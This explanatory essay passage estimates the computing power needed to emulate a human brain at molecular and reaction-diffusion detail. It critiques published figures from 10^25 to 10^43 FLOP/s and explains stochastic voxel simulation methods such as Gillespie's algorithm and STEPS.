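# The computing cost of emulating a brain at the level of molecules and reaction-diffusion chemistry

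## What it means to emulate a synapse at the molecular level

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the brain for the same reasons. This definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which uses "simulation" for a model that only has to match the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would hold the memory trace itself, or report that there is none.

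Brain emulations can vary widely in their level of detail. A coarse model gives each neuron little more than a voltage and a firing threshold, while a molecular model tracks the chemistry inside each synapse as concentrations, single molecules or atoms. Zanichelli and colleagues regard how much detail a faithful emulation needs as an open and strictly empirical question. The answer largely determines the computing power required, since published estimates for running a human brain's chemistry in real time range from about 10^25 to 10^43 floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) per second, or FLOP/s.

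### An excitatory synapse

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. At an excitatory synapse, which pushes the receiving neuron towards firing, the sending side is a swelling on an axon, the neuron's output fibre. The receiving side is usually a dendritic spine, a small protrusion on one of the branched input fibres called dendrites. A thin neck connects the spine's head to the dendrite, making the head a partly isolated chemical compartment. *Molecular Switches at the Synapse Emerge from Receptor and Kinase Traffic* models the head with a volume of 0.09 cubic micrometres, plus 0.01 for the postsynaptic density, the sheet of tightly packed protein just under the receiving membrane, for a total of 0.1 cubic micrometres (0.1 femtolitres).

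When a voltage pulse reaches the end of the axon, it opens calcium channels there. Close to an open channel, according to *Physiology of intracellular calcium buffering*, calcium rises within microseconds and falls just as fast once the channel closes. The opening of one or a few channels can trigger release, in which a vesicle (a membrane bubble filled with the transmitter glutamate) fuses with the cell's outer membrane and empties into the gap between the two cells. The glutamate crosses this gap of about 20 nanometres and reaches the receiving cell as a short pulse, which the spine model in *Modelling intracellular competition for calcium* represents as 1 millimolar for 1 millisecond.

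Glutamate binds two main kinds of receptor on the spine. AMPA receptors open at once and carry most of the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks their channel until the spine's membrane voltage rises. They therefore pass current only when glutamate arrives while the receiving side is already active, and much of what they let in is calcium. Free calcium in a resting spine is about 0.05 micromolar. In *A Glutamatergic Spine Model to Enable Multi-Scale Modeling of Nonlinear Calcium Dynamics*, a model calibrated against measurements, glutamate alone raises it to about 0.9 micromolar, and glutamate combined with a voltage rise brings it to about 9 micromolar. The dyes used to measure calcium's decay also slow it. When *High Speed Two-Photon Imaging of Calcium Dynamics in Dendritic Spines* modelled the decay without dye, free calcium returned to baseline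 within about 50 milliseconds.

A synapse changes its strength through enzymes that respond to this calcium. The best studied is CaMKII (calcium/calmodulin-dependent protein kinase II), an assembly of twelve subunits. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* (Nicoll and Schulman, 2023) describes how it strengthens a synapse. Calcium binds to a small protein, calmodulin, which binds to CaMKII and switches it on. Half-maximal activation takes 1.6 micromolar calcium, which is between the two peaks just given. The active subunits attach phosphate groups to one another, which keeps the enzyme working after the calcium has gone. The enzyme then binds to NMDA receptors, and extra AMPA receptors collect in the postsynaptic density, up to two or three times the original number, by steps that are still in dispute. The lasting increase in strength, called long-term potentiation, is the leading cellular model of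 memory.

The copy numbers (how many molecules of one kind a given volume holds) are small enough that a modeller could list every receptor in a spine on one page. Nicoll and Schulman estimate that the average spine synapse has roughly 50 AMPA receptors, 20 NMDA receptors, 200 to 300 molecules of the main scaffold protein PSD-95, and 80 complete CaMKII assemblies. Some of these figures are uncertain. *Inhibitory postsynaptic density from the lens of phase separation* gives about 450 CaMKII assemblies rather than 80.

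A synapse's time scales cover a much wider range than its sizes. Calcium levels change in microseconds beside a channel and in tens of milliseconds in the spine as a whole, while potentiation lasts for hours or longer. Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days, yet some memories last for decades. The time scales from calcium changes beside a channel to a ten-year-old memory span about fourteen orders of magnitude.

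The number of synapses in a human brain is known only roughly. The usual figure for neurons is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that modern estimates rest on only two studies of nine brains in total, and concluded that the data support no range narrower than 61 to 99 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom round to 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections. The web summary of the 2025 survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, still lists the human synapse total as "TBD". *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports a measured density of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in one region of human cortex, while the *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 0.66. At those densities throughout, a brain of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres would hold roughly 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. White matter holds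 very few, so 10^15 is probably too high, but the error hardly matters when comparing computing requirements that differ by many powers of ten.

### Four descriptions of the same chemistry

Molecules in a spine spread by random motion and react when they meet, a process modellers call reaction-diffusion. Modellers commonly compute it in one of four ways, each more detailed than the last.

A **rate-equation model** stores the concentration of each chemical species in each compartment, and differential equations give how fast each concentration changes. If A and B combine into C, for example, the reaction produces C at a rate proportional to the concentration of A times that of B. Splitting the cell into many compartments, with flows between neighbours, adds spatial gradients. The model tracks average amounts, so it leaves out chance and the fact that molecules come in whole numbers.

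The voxel method divides space into small compartments, called voxels, and stores a whole number of molecules of each kind in each one. Reactions within a voxel and jumps between neighbouring voxels happen at random, with the right average frequency. The method doesn't track where a molecule is within its voxel.

In the **particle method**, every molecule of interest has its own coordinates and moves in a random walk, and two molecules may react when they come close enough. The programs don't simulate water molecules individually, but represent their effect through the randomness of the walk. They also leave out molecular structure, treating each molecule as a point or a simple sphere.

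**All-atom molecular dynamics** computes the forces on every atom, including those in water, and moves each atom accordingly in steps of a few femtoseconds (1 femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). The forces determine shapes, folding and binding, so the method doesn't need reaction rates as inputs. It leaves out electrons, and the standard versions fix in advance which atoms are bonded, so they cannot simulate CaMKII attaching a phosphate.

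A more detailed simulation does not always give a different answer. In *Modeling reaction–diffusion processes in simplified to complex astroglial branchlet geometries*, Keto, Seppälä and colleagues (2026) used several programs to simulate the spread of 5,000 calcium ions through reconstructed branches of astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell. They measured disagreement as the typical gap between two results, as a share of the full range of ion counts. In the branches they tabulated, the particle program and the voxel program, each averaged over twenty runs, differed by less than 0.4 percent. The voxel program can also solve rate equations on the same mesh, and those results differed from its random runs by less than 0.3 percent. A separate rate-equation program was off by up to about 4 percent, which Keto and colleagues attribute mostly to its cruder rendering of the cell's shape.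 Concentrations are therefore good enough for modeling the average spread of several thousand ions.

### Six ions

A resting spine does not have several thousand free calcium ions. Take a concentration of 100 nanomolar, somewhat above the usual resting value, in a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres, which is 10^-16 litres:

10^-7 mol per litre × 10^-16 litres × 6.02 × 10^23 ions per mol ≈ 6 ions

If the ions come and go independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of six ions, the standard deviation is about 2.4, or 40 percent of the mean, and the spine has no free calcium about 0.25 percent of the time. At 50 nanomolar, the mean is three ions, the standard deviation is 58 percent of the mean, and the spine has no free calcium 5 percent of the time. At the 9 micromolar peak, there are about 540 ions, and the standard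 deviation falls to about 4 percent of the mean. A rate equation would give a smooth value in all three cases, and would do so even if that value corresponded to a third of an ion.

Random fluctuations matter most where the chemistry feeds back on itself. Some proposed memory mechanisms have two self-sustaining states, weak and strong. *Coupled feedback loops maintain synaptic long-term potentiation* explains that random fluctuations can switch a small system of this kind from one state to the other, and that equations for average rates cannot produce such a switch. The model in that paper has fewer than a hundred molecules of one key enzyme and at most about 150 AMPA receptors.

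However, the 40 percent figure applies to a single instant. An enzyme that takes many milliseconds to respond averages over many successive ion counts, so the signal it receives is much steadier than the instantaneous count. The example shows that a concentration is a poor description of calcium in a resting spine, but it doesn't show whether anything downstream depends on the difference.

### What the detail costs

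Sandberg and Bostrom estimate computing demand with a simple product:

cost in FLOP/s = entities × operations per entity per step × steps per biological second

An entity is whatever the model tracks, which may be a concentration in a compartment, a molecule or an atom. A biological second is one second of the brain's time, however long the computer takes to simulate it, so the formula gives the speed a machine needs to keep pace with the brain. The voxel method simulates random events instead of regular steps, so its calculation uses operations per event and events per second. All later estimates of the computing required use this formula.

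A rate-equation model might treat a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres as one well-mixed compartment with 100 chemical species. At the values Sandberg and Bostrom assume for chemistry, 1,000 operations per entity and 10,000 steps per second, this model needs 10^9 FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can deliver. An atomic model of the same spine would have to track about 10^10 atoms for the water alone. With steps of 2 femtoseconds, or 5 × 10^14 steps per second, and the same 1,000 operations per atom, it would need 5 × 10^27 FLOP/s. That is 5 × 10^18 times as much computation, and the shorter time step contributes more to the increase (a factor of 5 × 10^10) than the larger number of entities (a factor of 10^8).

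### When the small scale can be left out

Whether anyone has to pay such a price depends on scale separation, the condition in which one can predict large-scale behaviour without following the small-scale dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom give the laser as an example. Underneath, it is a crowd of atoms interacting with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but the growth and decay of the laser's modes obey equations of their own, and a model with only those equations is accurate. A digital computer is another: its logic operations sit so far above the electric currents that carry them that one can emulate an old machine bit by bit and ignore its electronics. Turbulence is their contrasting case. Its motions do not fall into well-separated sizes, and they hold that large-scale prediction then becomes impossible without simulating the whole microscale. (Engineers do get useful averages out of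 approximate turbulence models, so the contrast is a little starker than practice.)

Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation assumes the brain has at least one such cut-off between atoms and the whole organ. They suggest several possible places for it. One is the synapse, where a simplified model of the effects on signals and synaptic strength would replace the detailed chemistry. Another is between single molecules and concentrations, and the last is at the atoms, which would require a great deal of computation. The six ions are evidence against the cut-off at concentrations, at least for calcium in a resting spine. They are not evidence against the cut-off at the synapse, because the fluctuations may average out before they affect its strength, or may affect it in a way that a simple random term reproduces. But we cannot assume that small disturbances die away, since Sandberg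 and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions.

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, a model emulates a brain if both follow the same rule for getting from their present state and inputs to their next state, once the states are relabelled. The model's outputs must also stay within some tolerance of the brain's. A model of a chaotic system cannot meet this second requirement, because any error in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a softer standard, which lets an emulation diverge from the original if it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise or chaos. If a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behaviour is, for practical purposes,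 indistinguishable from something that brain might have done.

Emulating a synapse is considerably easier because the model only has to match the probabilities of molecular events, not each individual event. The model can draw its own random numbers, so it may have eight free calcium ions at a moment when the real spine had five. But if chance flips a certain kind of synapse from strong to weak about once in ten years, a model in which that happens every day does not emulate it.

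## Published whole-brain estimates, from 10^25 to 10^43 operations per second

Both ends of this range come from a single table by Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at successive levels of detail. For each of the five molecular levels, they applied the formula for computing power given earlier and estimated the memory needed to hold the emulation's state.

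| Level of detail | Entities | Operations per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 100 metabolites = 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteome | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins and metabolites = 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins × 10 states = 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
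| Distribution of complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins and metabolites × 100 states or locations = 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

The first four rows describe emulations that store amounts per compartment, as a rate-equation model does. Dividing a brain of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres into 10^16 compartments gives pieces of 0.1 to 0.15 cubic micrometres, about the size of the dendritic spine described above. The metabolome row covers metabolites, small molecules such as glucose that the cell's chemistry uses up and produces. Its estimate amounts to running the model of the well-mixed spine with 100 chemical species, at 10^9 FLOP/s, in every compartment.

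The proteome row adds proteins, bringing the total to 1,000 species. The next row gives each protein ten states, since a protein can behave differently once it carries a phosphate group or has bound a partner. The row after that allows 100 combinations of state and location for each species and shortens the time step from a tenth of a millisecond to a microsecond. These changes raise the estimate a thousandfold, from 10^27 to 10^30, with a factor of 100 from the shorter step and a factor of 10 from the extra variables.

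From the metabolome to single molecules, the memory required rises by a factor of about 3 × 10^8 and the computation by 10^18. Memory rises more slowly because a shorter time step requires more computation but no more storage. Sandberg and Bostrom assume one byte per variable in the first four rows and 31 bytes per molecule in the last, to record each molecule's type, position, velocity and state.

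### From electricity to chemistry

The next coarser row in the same table is electrophysiology, which tracks voltages and ion channels and requires 10^22 FLOP/s. Adding chemistry therefore seems to multiply the required computation by a thousand, but part of that increase arises because the rows count operations differently. The electrophysiology row has 10^15 compartments with ten variables each, and it assumes 1,000 operations per step for each compartment. The chemical rows assume 1,000 operations per step for each variable. Counting by compartment in both rows would lower the metabolome estimate to 10^23 FLOP/s, ten times the electrophysiology estimate. Counting by variable in both would raise electrophysiology to 10^23 FLOP/s and make the ratio 100.

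The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of a nerve impulse, give a rough idea of how many operations a model needs per variable at each time step. They have four variables. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that running them for one compartment in steps of a tenth of a millisecond takes about 10^6 FLOP/s. That is 100 operations per step, or 25 per variable. At this rate, electrophysiology would require 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s and the metabolome 2.5 × 10^23, a quarter and a fortieth of the published figures, respectively.

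When A and B combine into C, a program needs three multiplications to find how much reacts in one step, and three additions or subtractions to update the amounts. At that rate, 1,000 operations per metabolite would be enough for more than 160 such reactions for each one. Real programs need some extra operations because molecules also move between compartments, and because mixtures of very fast and very slow reactions often require solution methods that take more computation. Even so, 10^25 operations per second is probably too high by a factor of ten or more for what the metabolome row describes.

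### From 10^30 to 10^43

The estimate rises by a factor of 10^13 between the last two rows, more than across all the earlier molecular rows combined. The last estimate is based on individual molecules, nearly all of them water. A human brain contains roughly a kilogram of water, which is about 3 × 10^25 molecules. The time step also shrinks from a microsecond to a femtosecond.

Sandberg and Bostrom skip an obvious case in between, in which a computer follows every protein in the brain but none of the water. Their own factors are enough to price it. A brain contains something like 100 grams of protein. At a typical molecular weight of 50,000, that is about 10^21 molecules:

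10^21 proteins × 10^3 operations × 10^6 steps per second = 10^30 FLOP/s

This is the particle method applied to a whole brain. A microsecond step is reasonable because a protein drifting through a cell moves only about 8 nanometres in that time, not much more than its own width. Including the water multiplies the number of molecules by about 10^4, and shortening the step to a femtosecond multiplies the number of steps by 10^9, which brings the total to 10^43 FLOP/s. An intermediate case is to follow the brain's dissolved ions, which number around 10^23, as well as its proteins. This would take about 10^32 FLOP/s with a microsecond step, and somewhat more in practice because ions move faster than proteins.

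The protein calculation gives the same total as the row for the distribution of complexes because that row has 10^5 variables per compartment, and spreading 10^21 proteins over 10^16 compartments also gives 10^5 proteins per compartment. A table with as many entries as there are molecules will mostly contain zeros and small whole numbers, so listing the molecules themselves takes no more work than listing their concentrations.

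The factor of 10^9 is by far the larger part of the increase, and leaving out the water doesn't by itself remove it. Simulations of atoms take femtosecond steps because chemical bonds, including those in proteins, vibrate with periods of around ten femtoseconds. An average protein has about 7,000 atoms. Following only the atoms in proteins, at the same 1,000 operations and 10^15 steps per second, would require 7 × 10^42 FLOP/s, only slightly less than the published 10^43. The particle method needs far less computation because it ignores each protein's internal structure.

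Sandberg and Bostrom label their last molecular row "stochastic behavior of single molecules", which sounds like the particle method. Its cost is that of all-atom molecular dynamics. The atomic model of one spine in the previous section needed 5 × 10^27 FLOP/s, and 10^16 such spines would need 5 × 10^43. So 10^43 is a fair price for following the brain atom by atom, but it exceeds the cost of following its protein molecules one by one by a factor of about ten trillion. (The table has one further row, for quantum effects, to which they assign no total.)

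### Markram, Thagard and Tuszynski

Three other published figures are often compared with these. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulations of rodent cortex, said in a 2018 video that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this total but not the factors behind it. At 1,000 operations per entity per step and 10^15 steps per second, that would be enough to simulate only 4 × 10^11 entities, or about five per neuron, so Markram cannot have meant a simulation of every atom. His figure is within a factor of three of the 10^30 for following proteins without water, and he most likely meant some form of reaction-diffusion. In 2012 he had estimated that a very detailed brain simulation would need 10^18 FLOP/s, so his estimates too rise steeply at the molecular level, by more than eleven powers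 of ten.

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Thagard (2002) responded to forecasts that computers would match the human brain within a few decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Thagard replied that proteins also process information, and counted each one as a small processor. He multiplied a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and gave the product as 10^17, but the correct product is 10^20. He then supposed that one neuron might influence a million others through hormones, though he admitted that he did not know how to estimate this number, and arrived at 10^23 calculations per second. With the multiplication corrected, the same argument gives 10^26.

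The estimate is still unsound after the arithmetic is corrected. Thagard multiplies a number of proteins by a million, which is the number of neurons that one neuron reaches. He also omits Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second, so the product contains no rate to justify "per second". Thagard needed only a rough figure to show that Kurzweil might have counted too little. He compared models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and did not conclude that models of the mind must be molecular.

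Tuszynski (2006) counted the states of microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen a cell and serve as tracks for transport inside it. Microtubules are built from pairs of proteins called tubulin dimers. Each dimer has two flexible tails that can stand up or lie down, giving four arrangements. Tuszynski multiplied these by four possible electron states and two energy states to get 32 states per dimer. With 13 dimers in a ring and 1,250 rings in a medium-sized microtubule, he arrived at about 100 kilobytes per microtubule, a gigabyte per neuron, and 10^19 bytes for a brain of ten billion neurons. The states change about 10^9 times a second, which gives 10^28 operations per second.

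Here too the inputs don't quite give the result. A dimer with 32 possible states stores five bits, so 16,250 dimers hold about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. (Counting 32 bits per dimer gives 65 kilobytes, which may be where the 100 came from.) But the brain has about 86 billion neurons, not ten billion, so the two corrections nearly cancel. A more serious problem is that Tuszynski counts every change in a byte as a floating-point operation. Erasing one bit requires a minimum energy, known as Landauer's limit, which Carlsmith puts at 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. If each of the 10^28 changes erased a bit, the brain would give off at least 30 megawatts, but it uses only about 20 watts. Almost none of these changes can therefore be irreversible steps in a computation. Georgiev and Glazebrook (2007), in *Conformational Dynamics and Thermal Cones of C-terminal Tubulin Tails in Neuronal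 Microtubules*, also calculate that neighbouring tails influence each other too weakly to pass a signal along.

Secondary sources report Thagard's and Tuszynski's estimates differently. Sandberg and Bostrom correctly record 10^23 for Thagard and 10^28 for Tuszynski, but they also repeat Thagard's mistaken figure of 10^17 proteins. Carlsmith lists 10^21 for both, which matches neither original. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reproduces Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 list and warns that some of its entries "do not appear superficially credible to us".

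Thagard and Tuszynski estimated how much computing a brain does, whereas the molecular rows give the computing needed to imitate it in a particular way. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with the V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating the chip transistor by transistor would take far more than that, but the larger figure would not measure how much the chip computes. Likewise, counting the proteins or ion channels in a brain does not measure how much the brain computes.

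### Measurements and guesses

The largest total in the table has the best-supported inputs. The number of water molecules follows from the brain's weight and water content, which anatomists have measured. The femtosecond timestep follows from the speed of bond vibrations. The figure of 1,000 operations is about right for atoms, or slightly low, because an atom in water has about 400 others within a nanometre and a program must compute forces from most of them.

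The cheaper rows depend much more on judgement. Researchers have counted neurons, with the uncertainty described earlier, but 10^16 is a choice about how finely to divide the brain. So are the ten states per protein and the 100 states or locations. The proteome row has room for 1,000 species per compartment, whereas Thagard cites a textbook figure of about 10,000 kinds of protein in a typical cell. If every compartment needed all of them, that row and the two after it would each cost ten times as much. (Many proteins are probably absent from any given spine, so the smaller number may be the better one.)

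The time step is another guess. A model that advances by a tenth of a millisecond would miss the microsecond changes in calcium beside an open channel. Microsecond steps would raise the metabolome estimate from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP/s, the same as the estimate for protein complexes. The totals of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 are therefore too uncertain to rank the three levels of biological detail by the computing they need, although the uncertainty is too small to close the gap between any of them and 10^43.

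Carlsmith's impression is that the 2008 estimates were very rough, and he also found an inconsistency higher up the table. The row for a network of simple spiking neurons has 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second, which makes 10^19 FLOP/s, but the printed total is 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom had called their own numbers "quite debatable" but did not think this mattered much, because they were forecasting when computers would be fast enough. At the rate of progress they assumed, a tenfold error moved the date by only about five years.

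### Existing computers

El Capitan, the American supercomputer that headed the TOP500 ranking in November 2025, sustains about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If it could run at that speed on brain chemistry, one biological second would take the following times:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Computing time per biological second |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 64 days |
| Proteome | 10^26 | 1.8 years |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 18 years |
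| Markram's molecular simulation | 4 × 10^29 | 7,000 years |
| Distribution of complexes, or every protein without water | 10^30 | 18,000 years |
| Single molecules, water included | 10^43 | 1.8 × 10^17 years |

The last figure is about 13 million times the age of the universe. A machine several times faster than El Capitan would shorten all of these times, but not by enough to change which are short enough to be practical.

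The metabolome is the most detailed level that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop generally thought an emulation might need, and the choice of hardware matters more for that row. Chips built for AI perform many more operations per second, at lower precision. A cluster of 400,000 chips, each doing 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, would reach 10^21 per second and cut the 64 days to under three hours, provided the chemistry could be simulated accurately with only about three significant digits. That is doubtful, because each step changes most concentrations by very little and the change could be lost to rounding.

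Memory is a second obstacle. The emulation in the metabolome row needs 10^6 terabytes, nearly 200 times the capacity of El Capitan, which has less than 6,000. Carlsmith notes more generally that arithmetic is often not what limits brain models, and that processors sit idle if data cannot reach them in time. Neighbouring compartments would have to exchange molecules at every step, or 10,000 times per second of biological time, so an estimate in FLOP/s alone understates the difficulty.

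Hardware has also improved more slowly than the 2008 forecasts assumed. Sandberg and Bostrom projected a tenfold gain in supercomputer power every 3.9 years, starting from Roadrunner, which reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s in May 2008. More than seventeen years later, El Capitan is about a thousand times faster, so a tenfold gain has taken five to six years. At that pace, the leading supercomputer would reach 10^25 FLOP/s in the 2060s. Reaching 10^43 would take well over a century, and the trend would run into energy limits long before then.

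El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts. An equally efficient machine running at 10^25 FLOP/s would use nearly ten times as much power as humanity does today. Better hardware could in principle use far less. If each operation erased only eight bits, and each erasure used the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit, 10^25 FLOP/s would take 240 kilowatts and 10^30 would take 24 gigawatts, the output of about two dozen large power stations. At 10^43 FLOP/s, the same ideal machine would need more than a million times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Computers that erase almost no information could in theory avoid this limit, but ordinary processors erase bits with nearly every operation.

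## A Purkinje cell dendrite simulated as chemistry in small volumes

Sandberg and Bostrom had to guess how finely a chemical model must divide the brain and how often it must update each piece. We can check those guesses against simulations that neuroscientists have run. Some of the largest cover the dendrites of a Purkinje cell, one of the biggest neurons in the brain. Purkinje cells sit in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and each has a broad, flat tree of dendrites. These simulations use STEPS (STochastic Engine for Pathway Simulation), a program that a group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan developed, later with the Blue Brain Project. STEPS uses the voxel method, with tetrahedra as voxels because they follow a curved membrane better than cubes do. Cubes make the arithmetic simpler, and the results carry over roughly to tetrahedra.

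### Gillespie's algorithm

The voxel method needs a rule that makes random events happen at the right average rates. The standard rule is an algorithm that Daniel Gillespie published in the 1970s. It starts by giving every possible event a rate. If a bound pair of molecules can fall apart, the rate is the number of such pairs times a rate constant. If A and B can bind, the rate is the number of possible A-B pairs times a rate constant, divided by the volume of the voxel. The program then repeats three steps:

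1. Add up the rates of all possible events, and draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution whose mean is one divided by that sum.
2. Draw which event happens, giving each a probability proportional to its rate.
3. Update the molecule counts, recalculate the rates that depend on them, and go back to the first step.

Suppose a voxel of 0.01 cubic micrometres holds 5 free calcium ions, 200 free molecules of a buffer (a protein that binds calcium) and 30 buffer molecules that already carry an ion. With a typical rate constant of 10^8 per molar per second, each of the 1,000 possible ion-buffer pairs binds at a rate of about 17 per second, which gives a total binding rate of 16,600 per second. If each loaded buffer releases its ion at a rate of 100 per second, the total release rate is 3,000 per second. Together these make 19,600 events per second, so the average wait for the next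 event is 51 microseconds, and that event is a binding with a probability of 85 percent. After a binding there are 4 free ions, 199 free buffers and 31 loaded ones, and both rates change. The algorithm does not require the modeller to choose a time step, and in a well-mixed voxel its results have exactly the statistics of the random process it simulates.

Diffusion fits into the same scheme as one more kind of event, in which a molecule hops to a neighbouring voxel. A molecule that makes r hops of length h per second has a mean squared displacement of r × h² × t after t seconds. For diffusion in three dimensions the mean squared displacement is 6Dt, where D is the diffusion coefficient. The two agree if

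r = 6D/h²

The voxel in the example is about 0.22 micrometres on a side. If D is 100 square micrometres per second for calcium and 30 for the buffer, molecules hop out of the voxel at a total rate of about 960,000 per second, nearly fifty times the rate of all the reactions. About 98 percent of the events are therefore hops, and most of the hopping molecules are buffers. Chen and De Schutter (2017), in *Parallel STEPS*, found the same in a Purkinje dendrite without calcium influx, where the program spent most of its time on the diffusion of mobile buffers. These buffers started out evenly distributed, and nearly all of that work only kept them that way.

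### What a smaller voxel costs

At D = 100 square micrometres per second and h = 0.1 micrometres, a molecule hops 60,000 times a second. Halving h quadruples this rate, because a random walk with steps half as long needs four times as many of them to get as far. The number of molecules stays the same, so the total number of hops grows as h^-2.

The computation needed for a rate-equation model on the same grid grows much faster as h shrinks. The model stores a concentration for every voxel, and halving h gives eight times as many voxels. The simplest schemes, called explicit schemes, compute each new concentration directly from the old ones. They become unstable if the time step exceeds h²/6D, which is also the average time between hops. Halving h therefore also quadruples the number of steps, so the total computation grows as h^-5.

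| Voxel side (micrometres) | Hops per second for one molecule | Cost of random hops, relative to 0.1 | Cost of an explicit grid, relative to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15,000 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 240,000 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 6,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

(Implicit schemes, which solve for all the new concentrations together, can take longer steps, but each step needs more computation and a long step blurs fast changes.) If one hop and one grid update take similar effort, the random and grid methods need the same amount of computation at about one molecule per voxel. The grid method needs less when there are more molecules, because one update moves many at once. When there are fewer, most grid updates move fractions of a molecule, and the random method is faster and more accurate.

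Smaller voxels capture finer gradients, because the method treats each voxel as evenly mixed, but there is a lower limit on their size because two molecules can react only when they are in the same voxel. Take one A and one B in a volume V, and let D now stand for the sum of their diffusion coefficients. They hop relative to each other at a rate of 6D/h², and each hop puts them in the same voxel with probability h³/V, so they meet at a rate of 6Dh/V. About a third of these meetings are between a pair that has only just separated, which leaves roughly 4Dh/V for new meetings. This rate goes to zero as h does, so in the limit the simulation loses every reaction between two molecules.

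Real molecules do meet, because they have a size. If A and B react whenever their centres come within a distance s, the rate constant is 4πDs. Voxels can match this only if 4Dh is at least as large, so h must be at least about three times s. For proteins that react at 5 nanometres, the smallest usable voxel is about 16 nanometres across. Slower reactions allow smaller voxels, but the error becomes noticeable in voxels well above the minimum size. The fastest reaction in a test model that Chen and De Schutter use has a rate constant of 10^9 per molar per second, for molecules with a combined D of 190 square micrometres per second. By the same reasoning, it would run about 2 percent too slowly in voxels of 0.1 micrometres and 18 percent too slowly in voxels of 0.01 micrometres, unless the modeller raised the rate inside the voxel to compensate. Below these sizes, a simulation has to give molecules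 positions, as the particle method does.

### Faster ways to draw the next event

*STEPS 4.0* (Chen, Carel and colleagues, 2022) simulates a full Purkinje dendrite divided into 853,193 tetrahedra. The simpler of its two chemical models has 22 reactions and 8 diffusing species, which makes about 25 million possible events at any moment. Gillespie's original method searches the list of possible events one entry at a time, so the time per draw is proportional to the list's length. Gibson and Bruck's next-reaction method gives every possible event a provisional time and keeps these times in a partly sorted queue. The program takes the earliest event, then corrects only the times that this event affects. Updating an entry takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, or about 25 here. The composition-rejection method sorts events into groups with similar rates, picks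 a group, and then picks members at random until it accepts one, with a probability that depends on the member's rate. Its computing time per event does not grow with the length of the list.

These methods all still simulate one event at a time. Tau-leaping gives up some accuracy to simulate many events in one step. It advances time by an interval short enough that the rates barely change, and draws the number of times each event happened in that interval from a Poisson distribution. This saves a lot of computation when events are frequent and molecules are plentiful. When a voxel contains only a few molecules, even a few events change the rates significantly, so the interval has to be so short that tau-leaping saves little.

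Spreading the work over many processors is hard. If each processor handles one region of the cell, a molecule that crosses a border may arrive at a moment the receiving processor has already simulated, and that processor then has to go back and redo its work. Chen and De Schutter cite an exact parallel version that ran 8 times faster on 12 cores, and others that slowed down badly once the processors had to communicate over a network.

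Their own solution is operator splitting, which treats reactions and diffusion in turn. During a short window, each processor runs Gillespie's algorithm on the reactions in its own voxels. At the end of the window, it calculates how many molecules leave each voxel, moves them, and sends any that cross its border to the neighbouring processors. No processor has to undo earlier steps, but the timing of hops is slightly inaccurate. The window equals the shortest average time before a molecule hops out of any voxel in the mesh, so a single very small tetrahedral voxel can shorten it for the whole cell.

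### Why the calcium spikes vary

Purkinje dendrites produce bursts of calcium spikes, which are brief voltage peaks driven by calcium flowing into the cell. Recorded bursts vary in shape. According to OIST's *FY2012 Annual Report*, a spike generally has one to four smaller peaks of varying height. Haroon Anwar, Iain Hepburn and colleagues set out to explain this variety in *Stochastic Calcium Mechanisms Cause Dendritic Calcium Spike Variability* (2013).

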